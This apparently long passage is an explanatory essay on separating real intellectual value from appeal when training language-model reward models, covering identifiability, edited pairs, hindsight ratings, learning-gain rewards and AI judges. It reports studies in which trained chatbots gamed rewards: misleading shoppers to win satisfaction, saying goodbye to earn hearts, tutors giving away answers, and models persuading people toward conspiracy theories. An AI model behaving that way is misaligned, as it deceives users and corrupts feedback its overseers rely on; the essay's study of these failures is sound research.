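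Suppose an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is its value plus its appeal. Answer A scores 2 + 0 = 2, and answer B scores 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. With a one-point lead, B wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, although A has more value.

The votes would look the same if A scored 0 for value and 2 for appeal, while B scored 3 for value and 0 for appeal. In that case, B would be the better answer. Any other split with the same totals also fits the votes. Collecting more votes would measure the one-point gap more precisely, but it would not show how much of the gap comes from value.

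*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the formal standard. A model of how people choose is identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its choices contains enough information to infer an equivalent reward function. In the example, the choices are enough to infer the gap in total score but not the gap in value.

Inferring even the total reward from people's choices requires assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, prove that choices reveal differences in total reward if, among other things, no hidden trait affects both what people ask and what they like. Medical experts violate this condition if they ask about niche topics and enjoy technical detail. A reward model might then learn that everyone who asks about those topics wants technical detail.

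Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts new choices, but this check can't separate value from appeal, because appeal also helps predict choices. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that predicted new preferences accurately on three test tasks but led to poor behaviour when a system optimised them.

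In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions. For example, a person who pursues a goal perfectly acts exactly like one who wants the opposite and always picks the worst way to get it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally complex. Researchers therefore need some assumption about what people want, or how they go wrong, that doesn't come from observing their behaviour. Classifying the promise of a secret about coral reefs as appeal rather than value is one such assumption.

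A developer can learn more by intervening, though only about some biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. If an option succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes, the user perceives a success rate of 70 per cent and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 70 per cent of the time.

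To test whether a user's choices are biased, the developer could make an option the user trusts fail several times in a row. An unbiased user would abandon it, but one with strong confirmation bias would explain away the failures and keep choosing it. The test can miss a fixed bias, because a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure would react to the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. Deliberately giving people bad answers would also be hard to justify when they ask about their medicines.

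### Editing one feature at a time

Editing the answer is less harmful. If a developer removes B's appeal, B's score drops to 0.5, so A leads by 1.5 points and wins about 82 per cent of comparisons.

This design assumes that someone can edit out the appeal without changing the content. Language models usually do the editing, and they change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. Suppose B also contained typos that lowered its score by 0.4, to 2.6. A plain rewrite without typos would score 0.5, so the hook would seem to add 2.1 points instead of 2.5.

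Their solution is to have the model rewrite the answer twice, first removing the hook and then putting one back, and to compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the difference is 2.5 again. The method gives the right average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the rest of the answer.

The example also assumes that value and appeal don't interact, which is doubtful for explanations. Suppose one of B's three points comes from understanding that readers gain only because the hook keeps them reading. The plain version still scores 0.5, and the developer counts all 2.5 lost points as appeal, including that one. Training on this comparison would discourage a hook that helped people learn. This is a real risk because people remember more of what they read when they are curious.

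Even a perfect edit measures only how much a feature affects people's choices. Removing an analogy that clarifies a mechanism would change the votes in the same way as removing a passage that is merely appealing, so the editor still has to decide which features count as appeal.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the choices of four reward models differed from the majority verdict in 39.4 per cent of cases on average. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of these features (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to (0.36).

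Some of the bias toward appealing answers therefore seems to arise when a reward model learns from people's choices, rather than from the people themselves. When only one of the two answers in a training pair had a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and a reward model can exaggerate such patterns. But most of the people who judged the edited pairs had to justify their choices in writing, so they may have been more careful than ordinary users.

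To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the answer people had preferred and added an unwanted feature to the rejected one. Training on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the training overcorrected.

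### Finding appeal that nobody listed

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for unwanted features without a fixed list. It trains a language model to suggest why a reward model scored one answer above another. A second language model tests each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it, and the first model learns from the results. For one reward model, 48 per cent of the trained model's suggestions passed, compared with 36 per cent of GPT-4o's.

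From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six features that a reward model seemed to favour without good reason: padding, formal polish, repeating the user's own details, covering uses nobody had asked about, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. They added these features to rejected answers and trained three reward models to keep preferring the better answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives the models' percentage scores on a test of resistance to reward hacking.

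| Reward model | Before | With ordinary data | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Training on ordinary data alone produced 60 to 70 per cent of each gain, so the targeted edits helped less than a comparison with the untrained models would suggest. The experiments also tested which features raise a reward model's score, and readers may not like the same ones.

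The list shows how hard it is to decide what counts as appeal. In one example, a user says that a system's accuracy should be about 70 per cent and that it varies by about 2 points between runs. The edited answer adds an invented confidence level of 80 to 90 per cent, which deserves a penalty. But a reward model trained against precise statements of uncertainty might also penalise an answer that gave the range of 68 to 72 per cent, even though that would be more informative than just saying 70.

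*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build preference pairs around value. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers equally when both are paired with an unrelated question. For example, two answers about coral are equally useless for a question about tax returns, so differences in length or tone should not affect their scores.

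This method doesn't need a list of every kind of appeal. It improved average accuracy on a general test of reward models by up to 5.4 per cent, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. Its weakness is that it relies on the language model to define quality. If that definition leaves out whether a beginner could follow an explanation, the method won't help the reward model learn to account for it.

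### Asking about each quality separately

Developers could ask people to rate accuracy, insight and enjoyment separately, which would let someone call an answer entertaining but wrong. The main obstacle is the halo effect, the tendency for a good overall impression to raise ratings of specific qualities.

A simple version of the halo effect shows how much damage it can do. Suppose people rate accuracy as

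accuracy rating = value + h × appeal,

and enjoyment as appeal + h × value, where h is the strength of the halo. If h is 0.4, A's accuracy rating is 2 and B's is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the true gap of 1.5 shrinks to 0.5. At 0.6 the two answers tie, and above that people rate B as more accurate.

If the developer knows h, the two ratings together recover value:

value = (accuracy rating − h × enjoyment rating)/(1 − h²).

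With h at 0.4, B's enjoyment rating is 2.7, and the formula gives (1.5 − 1.08)/0.84 = 0.5, its true value. Researchers could estimate h from edited pairs. If removing B's hook without changing its content lowers its accuracy rating by 1 point and its enjoyment rating by 2.5, h is 1/2.5 = 0.4. This correction would work only if the halo were about equally strong across people and subjects.

A halo effect is hard to distinguish from a real connection between qualities. In UltraFeedback, a large collection of scored answers, scores for truthfulness and for following instructions have a correlation of 0.63. This may be because good models do both well, or because a good overall impression of an answer raised both scores.

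If insightful answers in the training data are usually also enjoyable, a reward model can confuse the two qualities even when the scores are right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on choices that depended one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. Models trained at a correlation of 0.6 predicted 67.8 per cent of choices between new answers with the same correlation, but only 59.7 per cent when the correlation was reversed. Models trained on uncorrelated data predicted 64.5 per cent in the reversed test. Developers who want to separate insight from enjoyment therefore need plenty of answers that are insightful but dull or entertaining but empty, and may have to write them on purpose.

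Separate questions also can't give raters knowledge they lack, so a reader who believes a wrong answer will still rate it as accurate.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Developers could also statistically adjust reward models for length and formatting, as researchers have done with leaderboards. This takes less work because it uses votes that developers already have.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation. The simulated people care only about content, but longer answers tend to have better content because a hidden factor increases both. The reward model has only a noisy measure of content, so it also uses length to predict quality, and a language model could raise its reward by padding its answers. After the adjustment, the weight on length is about zero and padding no longer raises the reward.

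The adjustment is right in this case because length has no effect of its own in the simulation. A real explanation may need more words to be clear, and a developer who gives length no weight would then remove value as well as appeal. This may be one reason adjusting the French leaderboard for style did not bring its ranking closer to those from tests with right answers.

Developers also can't adjust for features they haven't thought to measure. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, they first made sure their reward model's scores correlated little with response length. Average length then changed by no more than 2 per cent, but the chatbot learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye instead.

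### Waiting before asking

Developers could ask for a rating a week later, on the theory that value outlasts appeal. If B's appeal had disappeared by then, B would score 0.5 and A would win 82 per cent of comparisons without any editing.

Asking readers for feedback a week later may not separate value from appeal for many answers. A reader may remember the astonishing secret about the reef but forget how coral skeletons form. Many people also won't reply, and those who do may be the ones who liked the answer most.

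Delaying a rating also helps only with mistakes that people have had a chance to discover. In the ratings of Claude, for example, approval was lower among users who expressed regret, but not among those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Late ratings are therefore most useful for advice that people act on, such as how to fix a tap, and least useful for explanations they never test.

### Rating with hindsight

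Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the wait by simulating the consequences of an answer. They argue that people who rate advice at once are really rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and that a chatbot can improve this prediction by making false promises. They tested a remedy mainly in a simulated shop:

1. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer can't.
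2. The customer buys one or leaves.
3. A simulator reveals whether the purchase has the required feature.
4. The customer, who has dealt with two such chatbots, says which one served them better.

Standard training leaves out the third step. A large language model simulated the customer and the outcome. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of task. They scored the true benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

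One chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers and mislead them. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true benefit was −0.71. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given in hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the benefit was 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

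| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret (choosing to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, but the second rating revealed a large difference in how well the chatbots served people. A developer who relied on the first ratings would have missed it. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters when the outcome is clear.

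The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it doesn't see the conversation. Its mistakes then don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. When the researchers used the small chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator, the true benefit was still 0.12.

Feedback given in hindsight can still miss what a chatbot left out. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and the simulator would have confirmed that it had the right racks. By the researchers' measure, the benefit was 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer couldn't have known that a cheaper dishwasher also had adjustable racks.

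The same could happen with explanations. A reader may find out that what they learned is true without realising that the answer left out the most important part. Explanations are also harder to simulate than purchases. The shop's simulator only had to look up a feature in a table. A simulator for the reef answer would need a task that exposes a misunderstanding, such as predicting what happens to a coral kept in the dark, along with the correct prediction.

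### Using approval only above a floor

Developers could leave approval data as it is and limit when it counts toward the reward. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted heart reactions only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high. They expect this to allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation but not in every reply, though they have not tested it.

The experiment used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so a reply scored for hearts did not also need a good helpfulness score. Scoring every answer on both would still not be enough if approval could make up for poor help. The table shows three invented answers, first with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and approval at 0.3, then with a minimum helpfulness score of 7.

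| Answer | Helpfulness | Approval | Weighted total | Result with a floor of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 1 | 5.9 | Allowed |
| Clear and friendly | 7.5 | 2 | 5.85 | Chosen |
| Charming but thin | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | Excluded |

The weighted total ranks the charming answer first, while the floor excludes it and ranks the other two by approval. But above the floor, extra helpfulness doesn't affect the ranking. An answer with 7.1 for helpfulness and 9 for approval would beat one with 9 for helpfulness and 8 for approval, so training could push helpfulness down towards the minimum.

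The floor is also only as reliable as the helpfulness score. Meta's score came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between answers, which mix value with appeal. A separate fact check would make a better floor, especially since Han and colleagues found that their model of heart reactions distinguished poorly between factual and false answers.

### Which remedies add information about value

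A remedy adds information about value if the data it produces would depend on whether B's three points came entirely from value or mostly from appeal. Statistical control fails this test because it uses the same votes. Edited pairs produce new votes, but these show only what affects people's choices, so someone must recognise a kind of appeal before edited pairs can be used to remove it. A floor on helpfulness adds no information beyond the helpfulness score.

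Srivastava and colleagues' rewrites add information about value, but that information comes from a language model's judgment of quality. Accuracy ratings add some if the raters can check the facts, and later ratings add some if people have used the answer. Hindsight ratings add it most clearly, because true and false promises lead to different outcomes.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both an answer's average score and how much that score varies. Comparisons alone can't determine these two quantities, because doubling both would leave the predicted votes unchanged. Adding a small number of labels that record whether an answer exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds is enough to determine them. But if the people who apply the labels go by their overall impression, their labels will mix value and appeal just as their votes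 do. To learn about intellectual value, a developer would need labels that depend on whether the answer is true or on what its reader can do after reading it.

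## Can a model be rewarded for what its reader learns?

A developer could get such labels by measuring how a reader changes between starting an answer and finishing it, and could then reward the model for that change. The table lists four changes a developer could reward.

| Target | Reward | Has it trained a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning gain | Test score after reading, minus test score before | Only in part, through the predicted answers of simulated students |
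| Accuracy of belief | Error in the reader's belief before, minus error after | Yes, with a simulated reader |
| Value of information | Worth of the reader's decision with the answer, minus its worth without | Yes, with a simulated reader fitted to people's decisions |
| Compression progress | Length of the learner's description of what they have seen before, minus its length after | No, it remains a proposal |

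### Learning gain

If a reader gets 3 questions out of 10 right before reading and 7 afterwards, the gain is 0.4. Some of that gain may come from taking the same test twice, so the developer should compare it with the gain of readers who read a different answer. The developer also shouldn't pay readers for their gain, because they could earn more by failing the first test on purpose.

Researchers who train tutoring models usually replace the full test with something quicker. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected possible replies to a struggling maths student from human tutors and three language models. A student model predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o graded the reply's teaching, for example on whether it gave a hint without giving away the solution.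 The two counted equally:

score = 0.5 × chance of a correct answer + 0.5 × teaching grade.

The researchers then used DPO to train a small Llama model to prefer higher-scoring replies. The predicted chance of a correct answer rose to 65 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 45 per cent for the human tutors.

The model achieved this mainly by setting easier, more concrete tasks. In one example, a student was confused about the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sold for $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked for the total. The trained model asked what $50 divided by 2 was, which raised the predicted chance of a correct answer from 59 to 84 per cent. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but a correct answer here would show only that the student can halve 50. The reward also doesn't account for what the student knew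 beforehand, so a tutor can earn it by asking about things the student already knows.

The study involved no real students. Even in the conversations used as training data, GPT-3.5 played the student. When two people ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, their rankings barely correlated with each other (0.06) or with the student model's (0.08).

A tutor can also raise success rates by giving away the answer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025), who trained a tutor on whole conversations with simulated students. When they pushed the tutor to get problems solved immediately, it gave away more solutions.

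### How closely simulated students match real ones

Simulated students are cheap, but they rarely make the same mistakes as real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real middle-school students who had worked through maths problems with human tutors online. When a real student had made an error, a GPT-4.1 model told to behave like a student made the same error 2 per cent of the time. Small models trained on real conversations managed 5 to 8 per cent. GPT-4.1 reached only 19 per cent even when it had a summary of how that student behaved in the conversation.

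The prompted models also answered correctly too often. A tutor trained on them would get little practice with real misconceptions and would be rewarded for "teaching" students who already knew the answer. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that convincing language can hide this kind of unrealistic learning.

Records of real students can improve the simulation. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many learners' records, then adapted a copy to each of 60 people. For chess players, the copies predicted the person's actual move 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 simulating the same person. In maths, the copies did only slightly better, predicting 64 per cent of answers compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5.4.

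After reading a tutor's advice, the simulated chess players switched to the recommended move 91 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues count this as a strength, but they did not check whether the real players would have switched. A simulator that always took advice would score 100 per cent, even though most people are far harder to teach.

They also used the simulator to train a chess tutor. Experienced players judged that 90.5 per cent of its explanations contained no misleading factual error, compared with 75.7 per cent before this training. The figure was 71.6 per cent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, but that tutor's reward lacked the first tutor's penalty for misdescribing the board. Training with a poor simulated student may be worse than not training with one, though the penalty may explain more of the gap between the two tutors than the realism of their students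 does. Nobody tested whether either tutor improved anyone's chess.

Researchers are still working on better simulators. *PEARL* (2026), for example, trains a tutor to teach by asking questions, using a simulated student whose understanding and decisions they control separately.

The best evidence from real students concerns the choice of exercises. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot tutor. For a random half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem, using signals such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

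Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 56th percentile. The scores showed that the algorithm worked but came too late to train it, and the chatbot itself was never trained on students' results.

Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues classified, only 10 measured learning in people, and just one of those measured transfer or delayed retention.

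### Accuracy of belief

A developer could instead ask readers how likely they think a claim is before and after reading. Let p be the reader's probability that the claim is true, and let y be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The squared error, known as the Brier score, is (y − p)², and the reward is the amount by which it falls:

gain = (y − p_before)² − (y − p_after)².

Suppose a reader gives a true claim a 50 per cent chance.

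| What they read | New belief | Squared error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound explanation | 80% | 0.25 → 0.04 | +0.21 |
| A gripping falsehood | 20% | 0.25 → 0.64 | −0.39 |

Both texts move the reader by 30 points, so a reward for influence alone would treat them as equally good.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) defines as one whose expected score is best only when the stated probabilities match the true ones. Someone who is 80 per cent sure and says so expects an error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming to be certain would raise the expected error to 0.20. Counting right answers lacks this property, because a reader who is 51 per cent sure gets the same credit as one who is 99 per cent sure.

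Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a small Llama model on another proper score, the logarithm of the probability that a reader gives to the correct answer. Moving a reader from 50 to 80 per cent on the correct answer raises this score by 0.47, and moving them from 50 to 20 per cent lowers it by 0.92. The training scored only the reader's final belief, but scoring the change in belief would rank any two answers the same way, since a given reader starts from the same belief for both.

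The training had two stages:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same question. Another language model summarised them, stating each claim with more confidence the more often it had appeared, and the first model learned to write such summaries.
2. The model then wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to put probabilities on possible answers to a trivia question. The model earned more when the correct answer got a higher probability.

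Band and colleagues tested the resulting model on people as well as simulated readers. When people read its text, their confidence matched their accuracy much better than when they read text from a model trained only to be factually correct, and they were right at least about as often. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions.

A reward based on readers' beliefs can therefore make a model more honest about what it doesn't know. The result is weaker evidence about what readers learn, because Band and colleagues told them to ignore what they already knew. The trained model also relied on phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", which help readers judge how far to trust a claim but don't explain why it is true.

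Rewarding a model for its own accuracy is different from rewarding it for what its reader learns, because a model could become an excellent forecaster and still explain its forecasts badly. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, compares five proper scoring rules as rewards for a model's forecasts.

Scoring a reader's beliefs doesn't measure how the model changed them. A model that invents a statistic to raise a reader's confidence in a true claim from 50 to 80 per cent gets the same 0.21 as one that gives a sound explanation with the same effect. The developer could also ask the reader about the statistic, but can't test for every false belief a reader might pick up.

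### Value of information

Another possibility is to reward the model when its reader makes a better decision. If the reader would have chosen a₀ without the answer and chooses a₁ after reading it, then

gain = U(a₁, y) − U(a₀, y),

where y is how things really are and U is how good each choice turns out to be. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) sets out a framework of this kind for evaluating explanations of a model's predictions.

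Suppose someone finds a mushroom. Eating it is worth 1 if it is edible and −10 if it is poisonous, and leaving it is worth 0, so they should eat it only if they are more than about 91 per cent (10/11) sure it is safe. If the mushroom is edible, an explanation that moves them from 50 to 80 per cent sure it is safe has no decision value, because they still leave it. One that moves them to 95 per cent is worth 1, because they eat it. If the mushroom is poisonous, a text that makes them 95 per cent sure it is safe is worth −10.

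The developer has to use the real outcome rather than the reader's estimate. The misled reader believes eating the mushroom is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, so they would say the text had helped them.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.6, an openly available language model, to give readers hints about what to look for when deciding whether a short text was written by a person or an AI. They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers over four months and used them to train another model to predict how people will decide after seeing a given hint. They then rewarded Qwen for hints that were predicted to lead people to the right decision.

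In a new experiment with 1,277 people, readers with these hints were right 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent for readers with no hints. Readers whose hints came from models trained in other ways, including on 18,891 human choices between hints, were right between 51 and 55 per cent of the time. This is direct evidence that hints people prefer may do little to improve their decisions.

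Real readers were essential. When Shu and colleagues replaced the volunteers' decisions with a language model's, people given the resulting hints were right only 55.2 per cent of the time. With the original hints, the language model had been right 76.4 per cent of the time and people 51.3 per cent. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing, in which case its decisions would be weak evidence of which hints help people who can't.

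Readers can make better decisions without learning, though. A reader who copied a model that was right 76.4 per cent of the time would have beaten the readers with the best hints and learned nothing. The trained hints may have worked partly by letting readers copy the model. For texts by AI, 81.4 per cent of these hints pointed to features that people associate with AI writing, compared with less than 40 per cent under the other methods. Readers may have learned to spot these features themselves, or they may just have inferred the model's verdict from its tone. The study didn't include a later test without hints, which would help to distinguish the two.

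### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a target that needs neither a test nor a decision. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data interest a learner for as long as the learner is finding shorter ways to describe them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, measure the description in two parts, the learner's model of the data and whatever the model fails to predict. Progress is the fall in the total:

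progress = [L(M₀) + L(D | M₀)] − [L(M₁) + L(D | M₁)].

D is everything the learner has seen, M₀ and M₁ are the models before and after learning, and L is length in bits.

Suppose a learner has seen 1,000 ones and zeros and noticed no pattern, so describing them takes 1,000 bits. If the digits alternate, a rule of perhaps 20 bits can replace the whole list, and the learner's progress is 980 bits. If the digits came from coin tosses, each was as surprising as possible, but studying them yields no rule that shortens the list, so progress is zero. A learner rewarded only for surprise could watch television static forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem.

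This makes the measure attractive for explanations. A reader may know that reefs grow in clear, shallow water and that corals can starve after losing their algae, without connecting the two facts. Once they understand that the algae use sunlight to make food for the coral, both facts follow from that one idea.

Researchers have used compression progress as a reward for artificial agents, but training a language model on its readers' progress is much harder, because nobody can count the bits in a reader's understanding. A developer could measure how much a text helps another language model to compress its data, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that what helps a machine learn won't necessarily help a person. Measuring progress also takes a lot of work, because the learner has to study the material first, and the result goes out of date as the learner improves. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore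 look for ways to predict progress. They prove that a learner should expect less progress the longer it has gone without any, and confirm this in simple computer programs.

The target would also reward some false theories, such as a conspiracy theory that traces many puzzling events to one hidden plot. The measure penalises a theory for failing to predict a fact only if the reader has seen that fact, so a model could earn a high reward by leaving out contrary evidence. It could also present facts in a confusing order and then supply the pattern, as a mystery writer does.

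### Hard cases

Learning gain and accuracy of belief give full credit for memorised trivia whenever it is on the test. Band and colleagues trained on trivia questions and weighted them equally. A developer could give important questions more weight but would have to decide which ones are important. Decision value rewards trivia only when a decision depends on it, but for most readers it doesn't reward understanding black holes either. Compression progress handles trivia best, because an isolated fact takes about as many bits to store as it saves.

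A model that can predict the questions may teach to the test. *Cmprsr* (2025) describes a model that learned to shorten texts and was rewarded when another model could answer questions from the short version. The first model began listing many possible answers instead of summarising the text. Band and colleagues' method has a milder form of this problem. They turned each test question into the request for a paragraph, so a paragraph that answered only that question could earn the full reward. Drawing questions at random from a large pool would help, as would asking readers to solve new problems.

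Some of the best explanations show that the question was wrong. Suppose the test asks what percentage of a person's height comes from their genes. A good explanation shows that the question has no answer for one individual, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. A reader who understands this may leave the question blank and seem to have learned less than one who confidently writes "80". Accuracy of belief can't be scored here, because y has no correct value. The insight adds to decision value only if it changes what the reader chooses. Compression progress could in theory reward the new way of thinking, since it compares how well the old and new ideas account for the same facts.

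Philosophy and criticism often have no answer key. A test can check whether a reader remembers what Kant wrote, but not whether they are right to agree with him. It could ask them to raise a new objection, but then someone has to judge the objection. Scoring rules and decision values have the same difficulty, because they need a known outcome. Compression progress needs no key, but it can reward a bad reading of a poem as well as a good one, because an overly neat reading that ignores half the poem also makes scattered details fit together.

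### Cost, delay and privacy

Using real readers for every step of training would be very slow. Shu and colleagues' training settings imply that the model wrote about 27,000 sets of hints: eight for each of 1,130 texts, three times over. Collecting an average of 3.9 decisions on each set, as they did for the original hints, would require about 106,000 decisions, or about 20 months at the rate their volunteers worked. Training would also have to pause for results before each update.

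Tests of lasting knowledge take even longer. A simple comparison would need about 700 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Taipei. Adjusting for what students knew beforehand would reduce that number, but each comparison could still take months.

The most practical compromise is to train the model on feedback from simulated readers and check them against real readers throughout training, because the model's text will become unlike anything the real readers saw at the start.

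Measuring gains also means recording what people believed or couldn't do beforehand, and these records are sensitive when the questions are about health or politics. Chung and colleagues' platform stored students' messages and every change they made to their code. Shu and colleagues collected less, identifying volunteers only by an anonymous code in their browser. Removing names protects individuals, but a model that predicts which text will change a reader's mind would be just as useful to someone who wanted to mislead readers.

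### Rewarding influence over beliefs

Language models can change people's beliefs in either direction. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people discussed their own conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of Charlie Kirk with a model that argued against those theories. On a 100-point scale, their belief fell by about 7 points more than that of people who had an unrelated conversation. In an experiment from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against a theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it.

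If these ratings are treated as probabilities and the theory is false, the scoring rule would give the model 0.12 for arguing against the theory and −0.17 for promoting it, assuming the reader began at the average of 55 and moved by the average amount. A reward for changing minds would slightly favour promoting the false theory.

Researchers have already trained a reward model to predict how much a conversation will change people's beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes training it on 56,283 political conversations and using it to make chatbots more persuasive. A developer could use the same kind of data, plus an answer key, to reward a model for making people's beliefs more accurate.

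Whoever writes the answer key then decides what the model will persuade people to believe. If the key is wrong, the more effectively the model misleads its readers, the more reward it gets. Readers can't correct it by disagreeing, because their disagreement counts as error. Developers could reduce this risk by scoring beliefs only on questions with well-established answers, but this would leave out most of philosophy, criticism and politics.

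## Can someone other than the reader judge the value?

Readers can't object to a mistake they believe, and they rarely notice what an answer left out. Someone who knows the subject might catch both. A developer could therefore have an AI model judge the answer against a written standard, ask an expert to judge it, or wait to see how the whole field judges it later.

### AI judges with a written standard

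Anthropic describes how its model Claude should treat users in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Askell and colleagues warn that media designed to hold attention can fail people's long-term interests. They hope people will return to Claude as they would to "a trusted friend", for the "real positive value" they get and not out of compulsion.

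Askell and colleagues also distinguish people who want a result from people who want to learn. They consider reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse" it on reflection, as someone might who asks for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. This distinction is close to the one between satisfaction and intellectual value. But Askell and colleagues also want people to leave "feeling better off", and a reader who has just accepted a false explanation may feel that way. Honesty is a separate requirement in the document, so a judge would have to check both that the reader feels better off and that the answer was honest.

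A written standard changes a model only once a developer turns it into training data. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own answers during training. A developer can also give a judge model the standard and two answers, ask which answer fits the standard better, and train a reward model on these choices as if people had made them. A judge told to protect the reader's lasting interests could reject the gripping reef answer because it never explains how reefs form, and it could judge millions of answers this way at little cost.

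Much then depends on how the judge weighs different qualities. In a case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people and 21 language models compared two answers. All seven people found one answer more cautious and the other more direct, and none of the models took the opposite view. Yet the people preferred the direct answer by only 5 to 2, and the models by 13 to 8. A standard that favors both caution and directness doesn't settle such a case unless its writers explain how to weigh the two.

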